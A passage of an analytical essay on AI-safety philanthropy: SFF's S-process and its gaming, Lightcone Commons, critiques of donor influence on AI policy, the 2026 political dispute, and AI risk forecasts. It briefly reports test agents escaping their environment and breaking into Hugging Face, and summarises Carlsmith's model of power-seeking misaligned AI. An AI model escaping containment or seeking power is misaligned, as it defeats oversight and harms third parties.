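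American regulators will typically approve a safety rule that costs around $10 million for each life it saves, and every figure in the table easily meets that standard. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special concern for the far future, would justify far more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Philanthropists face a much stricter test than governments because they could buy bed nets instead.

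For that donor, the argument from people alive today is the better of the two. It needs fewer contested premises, and its conclusion depends on how much grants achieve. If a grant turned out to do a tenth as much as its supporters hoped, the money might be better spent elsewhere. The argument makes a strong case for funding AI work that has a plausible way of reducing the risk, but it doesn't establish that the next billion dollars will go to such work.

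### How the S-process works

Tallinn leaves most of the search to others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started with about $2 million that originally came from him, and each year it recruits a panel of evaluators, called recommenders. There were twelve in 2025. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the S in "S-Process" stands for "simulation", because the software lets the funder see how the grants would change if he trusted different people.

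Groups usually have to win a small advance, called a speculation grant, before the panel considers them. Each evaluator then draws a curve for each applicant they assess, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. For the simplest curve, they enter the value of the first dollar and the amount at which more money would be useless, and the software joins the two points. The evaluators read each other's notes, argue about the applicants they disagree on, and revise their curves.

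Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $300,000 each, and there are three applicants. The table shows how much good each evaluator thinks each successive $100,000 would do.

| Evaluator and applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana: policy group | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana: training course | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: laboratory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
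| Ben: policy group | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben: training course | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The software takes turns on their behalf, each time giving the next sum to whatever that evaluator values most. SFF has used steps of $1,000, but steps of $100,000 keep the example short:

1. Ana funds the laboratory (10).
2. Ben funds the policy group (9).
3. Ana funds the laboratory again (8). The policy group already has $100,000 from Ben, so more money for it is now worth only 5 to her.
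4. Ben funds the training course (8).
5. Ana funds the laboratory a third time (6).
6. Ben funds the policy group again (7).

The laboratory gets $300,000, the policy group $200,000 and the course $100,000. On her own, Ana would have given the policy group $100,000. Because Ben paid for it, she could give that money to the laboratory instead.

Tallinn decides how much money each evaluator controls by drawing similar curves for the evaluators, and this can change the outcome a great deal. In 2025 SFF expected each of two groups, three evaluators concerned with freedom and three concerned with fairness, to direct $2 million to $4 million. The freedom group ended up directing $14 million and the fairness group $1.8 million.

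MIRI received $1,561,000 on the recommendation of the freedom group and only $46,000 from the six evaluators on the main panel. The main panel may have thought little of MIRI. The small sum may also mean only that somebody else paid first, since Ana gave the policy group nothing even though she liked it.

### How to game it

Ben can do better by understating how much he values the policy group. If he claims that its first $100,000 is worth only 4 to him and its second only 2, he spends his first two turns funding the training course. Ana then pays for the policy group on her third turn, and Ben gives his last $100,000 to the course too. The grants are now worth 27 instead of 24 by his real values, and 25 instead of 36 by Ana's.

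Applicants can exploit the shape of the curves by presenting larger plans, whether or not they need the money. Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar at 10 and stops giving when the value of another dollar falls to 5. A group that says it could use $200,000 will get $100,000, while one that says it could use $400,000 will get $200,000.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF evaluator four times, complained in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* about the incentive donors create when they ask only what one more dollar would do. A charity that pays for its best project first will then look worse than one that leaves its best project unfunded and asks for help.

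### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, opened the method to other donors. His team had helped develop SFF's software and had tried a similar system called Lightspeed Grants. The announcement, *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, called the assumptions behind that system's allocations "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible".

In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) planned a funding round every three months and expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first. Donors rank projects, evaluators or both in the order they would fund them. When two donors want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $4 million and would give the project up to $100,000, while the other has $1 million and would give up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, paying $80,000 and $20,000,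 and the smaller donor pays the remaining $50,000.

Habryka also dropped several of SFF's rules. Evaluators no longer have to look at every application or attend scheduled meetings, and applicants no longer need a speculation grant. Donors can give people they trust a budget for immediate grants. If one of those people gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 from that round goes back into the budget.

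Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, and the platform charges 3 per cent, with discounts for large donors. The 2 per cent pays evaluators for work that SFF's evaluators found exhausting, but it also gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like. Mowshowitz, who signed up as an evaluator and so stands to earn this fee, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people could game the system somewhat but that it would be obvious. Gaming would plausibly be obvious on a small panel whose members know each other, but it will be harder to spot as the platform grows.

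### Panels and programme officers

Programme officers make most of these choices at Coefficient Giving. They work full-time in one field, may spend months helping a founder start an organisation, and can follow a grant for years. SFF asks its evaluators for about 30 hours. In 2026 they had more than 200 applications, which leaves less than nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz spent longer than that and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". Evaluators with so little time rely on what they have already heard about a group, which favours applicants with friends in the field.

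A panel also tends to miss harm. An applicant needs only one enthusiastic evaluator, and an evaluator who thinks the project is dangerous can do little except try to persuade the others. Habryka deliberately gave donors and evaluators in Lightcone Commons no way to block one another's grants. Even if nobody funds anything harmful, the panel will be too optimistic on average, because each project gets its money from whoever overrates it most, just as the highest of ten unbiased estimates is likely to be too high. To correct for this, SFF uses an imaginary evaluator who holds the average opinion of the real ones, but in 2025 that evaluator directed only about a tenth of the money.

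Programme officers are more likely to miss small, strange or controversial projects. A salaried specialist can hardly justify a week's work on a $4,000 grant, and an officer who fears embarrassing the foundation will avoid some good ideas. If one officer covers a whole field, one of that officer's mistaken beliefs can shut out every group that doesn't share it. Under the S-process, a group that eleven evaluators dismiss can still get money from the twelfth.

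Moskovitz now uses both methods. In its 2026 round, SFF recommended $542,000 from him for Epoch AI, less than 1 per cent of what Coefficient had committed to the group. The panel's opinion hardly matters for a group that large and established, but it matters far more for Dovetail, a small research group for which SFF recommended $1 million from Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn in the same round.

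## The case against letting donors steer AI research and policy

Programme officers and panels answer to the person whose money they spend. If Tallinn or Moskovitz chooses badly, nobody can vote him out. Some critics therefore object to the donors' power itself, however carefully the donors use it. Academic critics, mostly on the left, say that private donors have decided which dangers of AI are taken seriously. Critics in the Trump administration and the technology industry say that donors fund alarm about AI to get it regulated.

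### Who chose the research questions?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the race to build AGI grew out of a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and criticised the billionaires who finance them. They would rather engineers built systems with a defined purpose because, they argue, nobody can properly test a machine that is meant to do everything. They and the funders agree about testing more than either side usually admits. The history they describe supports their complaint that the public never got to choose between AGI and narrower systems, but it cannot settle whether AGI is dangerous, because an idea with disreputable origins can still be true.

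Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the study of existential risk from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they asked researchers to separate the question of how humanity might die out from longtermist beliefs about how good the far future could be, which most people do not share. They also wanted the public to have a say in policies meant to prevent extinction. Cremer later wrote that senior scholars had privately warned them they could lose funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised the movement's central figures. Her account does not name the scholars, and it is evidence of what they feared rather than of anything a funder did. But when a field has very few funders, that fear is enough to stop some criticism from being published.

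In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community decides what counts as knowledge, examining its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, and that members carry the results into companies, universities and policy organisations.

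This can happen without anybody being dishonest. Suppose 100 researchers are evenly divided over whether AI might cause extinction, and a donor funds 40 of the worried ones and 10 of the sceptics. Nobody has changed their mind, but 80 per cent of the funded researchers are worried, and a senator's aide who phones ten of them will hear something close to a consensus. Nobody objects when a cancer charity funds people who think cancer matters, but a donor's selection becomes a problem when officials treat the people selected as an independent sample of expert opinion.

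Some critics doubt that donors should rank causes at all. The New Republic compares a charity that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work with bed nets, which it calculates could save as many as eight lives for the same money. At GiveWell's current costs the number would be about two, but the objection would be the same. Donors may make such comparisons with their own money, but the magazine objects that some effective altruists treat the answer as objectively correct, so that people who choose differently seem to be doing wrong.

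Torres has since become more polemical and now calls the movement a cult, but *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) contains an example that still supports the academic case. The Centre for Effective Altruism's umbrella organisation bought a large country house in Oxfordshire, for $18.5 million by Torres's account, and most people in the movement learned of it only when Torres tweeted about it. If members cannot see how their own institutions spend money, outsiders have even less chance of holding those institutions to account.

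### The fellows in Washington

The best-documented case of donor influence on AI policy involves government staff. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit whose founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million the next year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

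Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* page, which advertised places starting in 2023, offered applicants training, a mentor and help finding a host office. The fellowship then covered their full cost for 6 or 12 months, with a possible second term. This is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the federal government. Other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund fellows.

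Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three senators to prepare AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest, partly because of the donors' ties to AI companies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts on Capitol Hill through a supposedly independent foundation.

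Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. However, Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed ideological diversity and asked for no particular worldview. The document shows that the donor's interests shaped the first advertisement, though not that anybody rejected sceptics.

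### What did the fellows change?

Politico showed that the fellows had access. At least two of them attended a closed Senate forum on AI with technology executives, and Open Philanthropy told applicants on a web page that they would help draft legislation. Politico did not identify any bill or clause that would have been different without them. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. The office of Todd Young, one of Schumer's three senators, said its fellow had little to do with AI.

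The gap remained two years later, when the Washington Examiner noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican offices in Congress and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited some. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls.

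The fellows' careers are better evidence of lasting influence. Founders Pledge's supportive assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service.

The evidence about the think tanks is stronger. The RAND Corporation received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by another billionaire. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the plan was not yet final and that donors could not influence its analysis. In October Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting that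 its work had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming executive action. People do exaggerate their influence to colleagues, but this is still a direct claim by the head of a funded organisation that its work affected national policy, and there is nothing comparable for the fellows.

Critics worried that licensing might protect the largest companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who also feared that talk of extinction would crowd out present harms, expected only a few firms to be able to comply. Levine answered that the rules would apply only to the most advanced models, so they would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups. Whether start-ups are spared depends on which models the law covers. If every developer needs a $20 million licence, OpenAI can easily afford it but a start-up with $10 million can't. If only the largest models need one, the start-up pays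 nothing until it tries to compete with OpenAI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to require licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

### The charge of manufactured alarm

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI czar and still advises him, has made a different case against the funders for years. He calls the organisations they support the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) summarises his argument as a warning that they want strict rules that would handicap America against other countries. Sacks also accuses companies like Anthropic of stressing safety so that regulation will hurt their competitors. He believes the final aim is "Global AI Governance", a claim that *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026)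 treats as a conspiracy theory.

The dispute became national news in September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed in July that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Four days later Dario Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business endorsed his call. Chipmakers' shares fell. Trump called the danger a hoax and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

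The Pentagon then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, with a picture of Trump. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". The Pentagon already had a grievance against Anthropic, which had refused earlier in the year to let the department use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also coined the phrase "defective altruism" earlier that year.

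Later that month Axios obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House, apparently written by one of Trump's political advisers. Its author called the movement "globalist" and cultish, Yáñez-Richards reported for the news agency EFE. According to AFP, the author also accused it of putting "shrimp over families". Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, made a more serious argument. He compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism because he thought both rested on a small group that claimed special knowledge of the future and wanted to restrict everyone else for their own good.

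The strongest evidence for Sacks's side is Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI regulation among Trump's supporters. The partisan newsletter The Dossier traced it to staff of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, and said that NBC News had confirmed the connection. The newsletter also said that a journalism charity close to the effective altruism movement paid the NBC reporter's salary. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* quoted an accusation that the wider movement had hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". If the people Humans First approached did not know who had founded it, they had reason to feel misled, but that does not make their opinions fake. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter in May asking Trump to have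 powerful new models examined before release.

The wider charge that the alarm is manufactured is harder to defend after the events of 2026, which included a real attack on Hugging Face. Mowshowitz argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that if companies were using fear as marketing, they would not discourage their employees from talking about extinction, and worried employees would not need to resign before speaking. This is a good reply to the claim that companies manufacture the alarm, but it hardly applies to nonprofits, which want people to speak.

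### What the maps of grants establish

Within weeks, critics were publishing maps of who funded whom. A blogger who writes as DataRepublican announced a map of the movement's network with an essay on why it was dangerous. DataRepublican mainly argues that nobody can calculate the value of the distant future, which is a fair objection to longtermism, but also claims that effective altruists need only a non-zero chance of extinction to justify acting. Karnofsky rejected that reasoning in 2011, and Greaves and MacAskill defend longtermism partly by arguing that the probabilities they rely on are not so small. Further on, DataRepublican suggests that effective altruists would work with China to stop AI, but many of them support the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China.

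The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, went through the people and groups involved in the events from July to September one by one. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise an open letter in which 1,300 AI company employees asked for a slowdown. Encode has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, have founders and staff with long histories in the movement, and Coefficient is among Redwood's largest donors. The article gets some details wrong. It says Tallinn runs the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded but Max Tegmark leads, and it counts having an account on the EA Forum as a tie. But it is right on the basic point that many of these people share funders, and have worked together or know each other socially.

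The newspaper concludes that they made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Shared funding is poor evidence for that, because in a small field almost any group of organisations will share a funder, whether or not they coordinated. Suppose one donor funds 60 per cent of AI safety organisations, and five organisations in the field respond independently to an incident. The chance that the donor funds at least one of the five is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 per cent. The chance of finding some link is even higher if former employers, flatmates and forum accounts also count.

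The timing is better evidence. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, which came from an account less than a week old, and a lawyer at Encode was among the first to share the post. Coxon clearly prepared his announcement, and others may have known it was coming, but people who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first. To show that funders had directed a campaign, the authors would need something like messages between the groups, shared drafts, or grants that depended on joining in, and they produced none. The open letter was coordinated, but its organisers publicly acknowledged their part.

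### The replies

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine helped to inspire the movement, answered the administration in October. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026), he wrote that donors following the charity evaluators' advice were expected to save over 340,000 lives, and he accused the administration, which had cut foreign aid, of attacking the movement in bad faith. The memo had quoted Singer's most controversial views on unrelated subjects, and he objected in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that nobody had shown these views had influenced the movement. Singer has often complained that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction. He cited a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61 per cent would have put the movement's resources into relieving present suffering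 and 35 per cent into long-term causes.

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory, telling AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that he saw the attention as a reason to explain them better.

Both men mostly defend effective altruists' goals. Defending those goals doesn't answer the academic critics' question about who gave donors the authority to pursue them, because a movement can save hundreds of thousands of lives and still have too much influence over AI policy.

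*The Economist* took that question more seriously in an October leader, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. The leader called the movement "admirable, but dangerous". It said effective altruists had repeatedly been right about the speed of AI progress, and that the administration's description of them as fanatics was too crude. But it warned that many of them in Silicon Valley trust only themselves with powerful AI, and that a small group pursuing one objective could go wrong in the same way as the machines they fear. The warning applies more to the people who run AI companies, and to a donor such as Tallinn, who has firm views on policy, than to Coefficient, which splits its budget because it does not trust a single objective.

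### How much money is on each side?

Defenders of the funders often point out that technology companies have far more money. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). That was 23 times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first Horizon fellows.

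A fuller count raises the donors' total and shows that they were not a minor force in this debate. Between 2019 and 2023, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures committed $97 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $15.5 million to RAND and nearly $15 million to Horizon. That is about $127 million, or $25 million a year. The five companies lobbied on taxes, competition, privacy and much else. If less than a third of their effort went to AI, they spent less on lobbying about it than one couple spent on Washington's understanding of AI and related technology. The comparison is rough, since think tanks also do research unrelated to any bill, and companies have other ways to gain influence, such as campaign money and trade associations.

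Donors have much less money to put into AI research than companies do. The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in a single round in February 2026. That is about 16 times what all the funders on Manifund's list expected to give to AI safety in the whole year. Not all of that capital will go into research, but companies have far more power than donors to decide what kind of AI gets built. Critics who want research to serve public choices have at least as much reason to object to companies as to donors.

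### When is a donor's influence legitimate?

Research grants and policy grants need different standards. Nobody has to act on the results of alignment research, and a government that dislikes them can pay for other research. Citizens have a stronger claim to know who helped to write a law, because they all have to obey it.

One reasonable test of a foundation is whether the officials it hopes to influence, and their voters, can see who is paying. The Horizon fellowship partly passes. Its website listed the fellows' names and host offices, and Open Philanthropy's role was on record, but Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Alstott's licensing plan does worse, because dozens of congressional staff were reading it when the public could not see it. Humans First fails if it hid its origins from its supporters. The same test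 applies to industry groups. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, linked a political fund with ties to OpenAI to anonymous accounts that mocked the fund's opponents.

Officials also need to be able to refuse the help. A senator can ignore a fellow's advice or dismiss the fellow, while most people have no such power over a donor. But an office with no other expert has little basis for disagreeing with a fellow. Zwetsloot hopes that government will one day employ enough specialists to make programmes like his unnecessary, partly so that corporate lobbyists cannot overpower it. Publicly funding those specialists would address more of the critics' concerns than banning fellows, and a ban would leave the same offices more dependent on companies.

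Finally, donors can fund people who disagree with them. Civil rights groups that care more about AI's present harms briefed Congress in September 2023, but Raji thought the effective altruists' network far outmatched them. Levine said that Open Philanthropy already supported many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. Tallinn went further in 2025 with his separate freedom and fairness panels, though he still decided how much each could spend.

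## How soon and how likely: the forecasts behind the grants

How much a donor should spend on AI depends partly on when it could become dangerous and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a lower priority, if he had not seen at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He based that figure largely on undocumented conversations. Open Philanthropy and other funders then spent several years paying for estimates that outsiders could examine in detail.

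### Cotra's forecast from the brain

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. She published her answer in September 2020 and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) that the conclusions were not yet the organisation's "institutional view".

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the techniques of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that much. She took the human brain as her guide because it shows that general intelligence is possible. But it is unclear what counts as training a brain, which might be one childhood or the whole of evolution, so she made six estimates and weighted them by plausibility. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out the method step by step.

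| Basis of the estimate | Arithmetic operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
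| A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that all six were far too low. Feedback matters because the work a system does before getting it uses computation. A system that writes sentences can find out almost at once whether it did well, while one that runs research projects may have to work for months first.

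For the second half of the calculation, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training runs would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the biggest economy's output. She put the probability at about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100.

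### One wrong number

Cotra was right that more computation would keep producing better AI, and she came close on spending and prices. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* traces most of her error to algorithms. "Effective" computation, which counts extra chips and better use of them, has multiplied by about 10.7 each year. Cotra and a colleague who later extended her model had expected it to multiply by 3.6.

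GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Cotra's most heavily weighted estimate was 300 billion times that. If training compute grew 3.6 times a year, it would reach that level in about 21 years, by 2041. At 10.7 times a year, it would take about 11 years, until 2031.

She had said in the report that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers find it easier to improve on a simple benchmark. For the most advanced AI, the computation needed actually halved in under eight months. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained early on that this elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, including the forecast for algorithms.

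In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 35 per cent by 2036. Her main reason was that her earlier threshold had been too high (Cotra 2022, *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*). She had pictured AI that could do nearly all the work of remote scientists. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, since the resulting systems would soon learn to do the rest. This is a better argument than any of the six anchors, but it makes the date depend heavily on how one defines the event.

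### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the danger from AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats humans at skills such as science or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
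| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate of the risk to more than 10 per cent in 2022. This includes futures in which people survive but never regain control, so it is not an estimate of extinction alone.

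Yudkowsky and others distrust this way of calculating, because almost anything looks unlikely when split into enough steps. Six steps at 70 per cent each give 12 per cent, while six at 90 per cent give 53 per cent, so people who hesitate to write down 90 will end up with low totals. The format also leaves out any route to disaster that skips a step. But readers can use it to see where they disagree. Among the reviewers whose comments Open Philanthropy published, David Thorstad put the total at 0.00002 per cent and Nate Soares of MIRI put it at more than 77 per cent.

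### Prizes for changing the funders' minds

The FTX Future Fund published its probabilities in September 2022 and offered prizes for essays that changed them. It gave a 20 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by 2043, and a 15 per cent chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, loss of control would lead to extinction or a similar disaster. An essay that persuaded the fund to move the second figure below 7 per cent or above 35 per cent could win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent could win $1.5 million. The fund collapsed within two months and never judged the contest.

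Open Philanthropy revived the questions in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes, divided among six essays. Most of them argued that AI would come later or be less dangerous than the funders believed. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, who shared the top prize, based their argument on interest rates. People who expect to become much richer or to die soon have less reason to save. Either expectation should raise long-term real interest rates, but these were low, so investors evidently did not expect transformative AI for decades. AI has since advanced faster than most people predicted, but the explosive economic growth in the argument has not appeared, so investors may yet be right.

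Quintin Pope, the other top winner, disputed an analogy some researchers drew between AI and human evolution. They expected AI to leap suddenly beyond human control, as human abilities had once outpaced evolution. Pope argued that humans leapt ahead when culture let them pass on what they learned, which evolution could not do, and that AI training will produce no comparable leap.

Alex Bates, who won a smaller prize, examined how Carlsmith's method works when people are unsure about every step. If two steps are each equally likely to have a true probability of 10 or 70 per cent, their product is 1 per cent in one case out of four, 7 per cent in two and 49 per cent in one. The average is 16 per cent, the same as multiplying the two steps' averages of 40 per cent, yet in three cases out of four the danger is 7 per cent or less. This uncertainty does not change the decision of a donor who maximises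 expected value, but it makes research that reveals which case is real much more valuable.

If the essays altered Open Philanthropy's budget, it is hard to see where. Its giving to AI has since grown several times over.

### Superforecasters and specialists

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy and others. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy, hoping that the two groups would converge.

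In a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI specialist put it at 3 per cent.

By 2025 the institute could check 38 shorter-term questions, including four on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

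| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. On each of the four questions, specialists had given the actual result two to four times the probability that superforecasters had. This is evidence for the specialists' view of AI progress, but the four results are not independent, because most of them reflect the same surprise about language models.

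The specialists may also have expected more of technology in general. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

Accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk. The specialists' better record on AI benchmarks is a reason to trust their forecasts of next year's benchmarks, but it does not show that 3 per cent is a better estimate of the risk of extinction than 0.38 per cent.

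### The funders' timelines in 2026

Berger spent most of his career at Open Philanthropy on health and policy, and at first doubted that his colleagues' work on AI was as important or as tractable as they thought. For several years he half expected progress to slow. In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, he admitted that people with short timelines had been much more accurate than he had, and that continued fast progress now looked like the default. He added in a footnote that extrapolating recent growth this way also drives bubbles.

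Part of his evidence was the "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation group METR, defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes half the time. It rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The true figure for February could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not complete.

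In January Cotra predicted that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this far too low, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she guessed that it would pass 100 hours. In November METR reported up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, on a new and harder set of tasks. Her January prediction looks better against that result, but the change of tasks makes the comparison unreliable. At that doubling time, 12 hours in February would have grown to about 70 by November.

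METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. METR's best guess was that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

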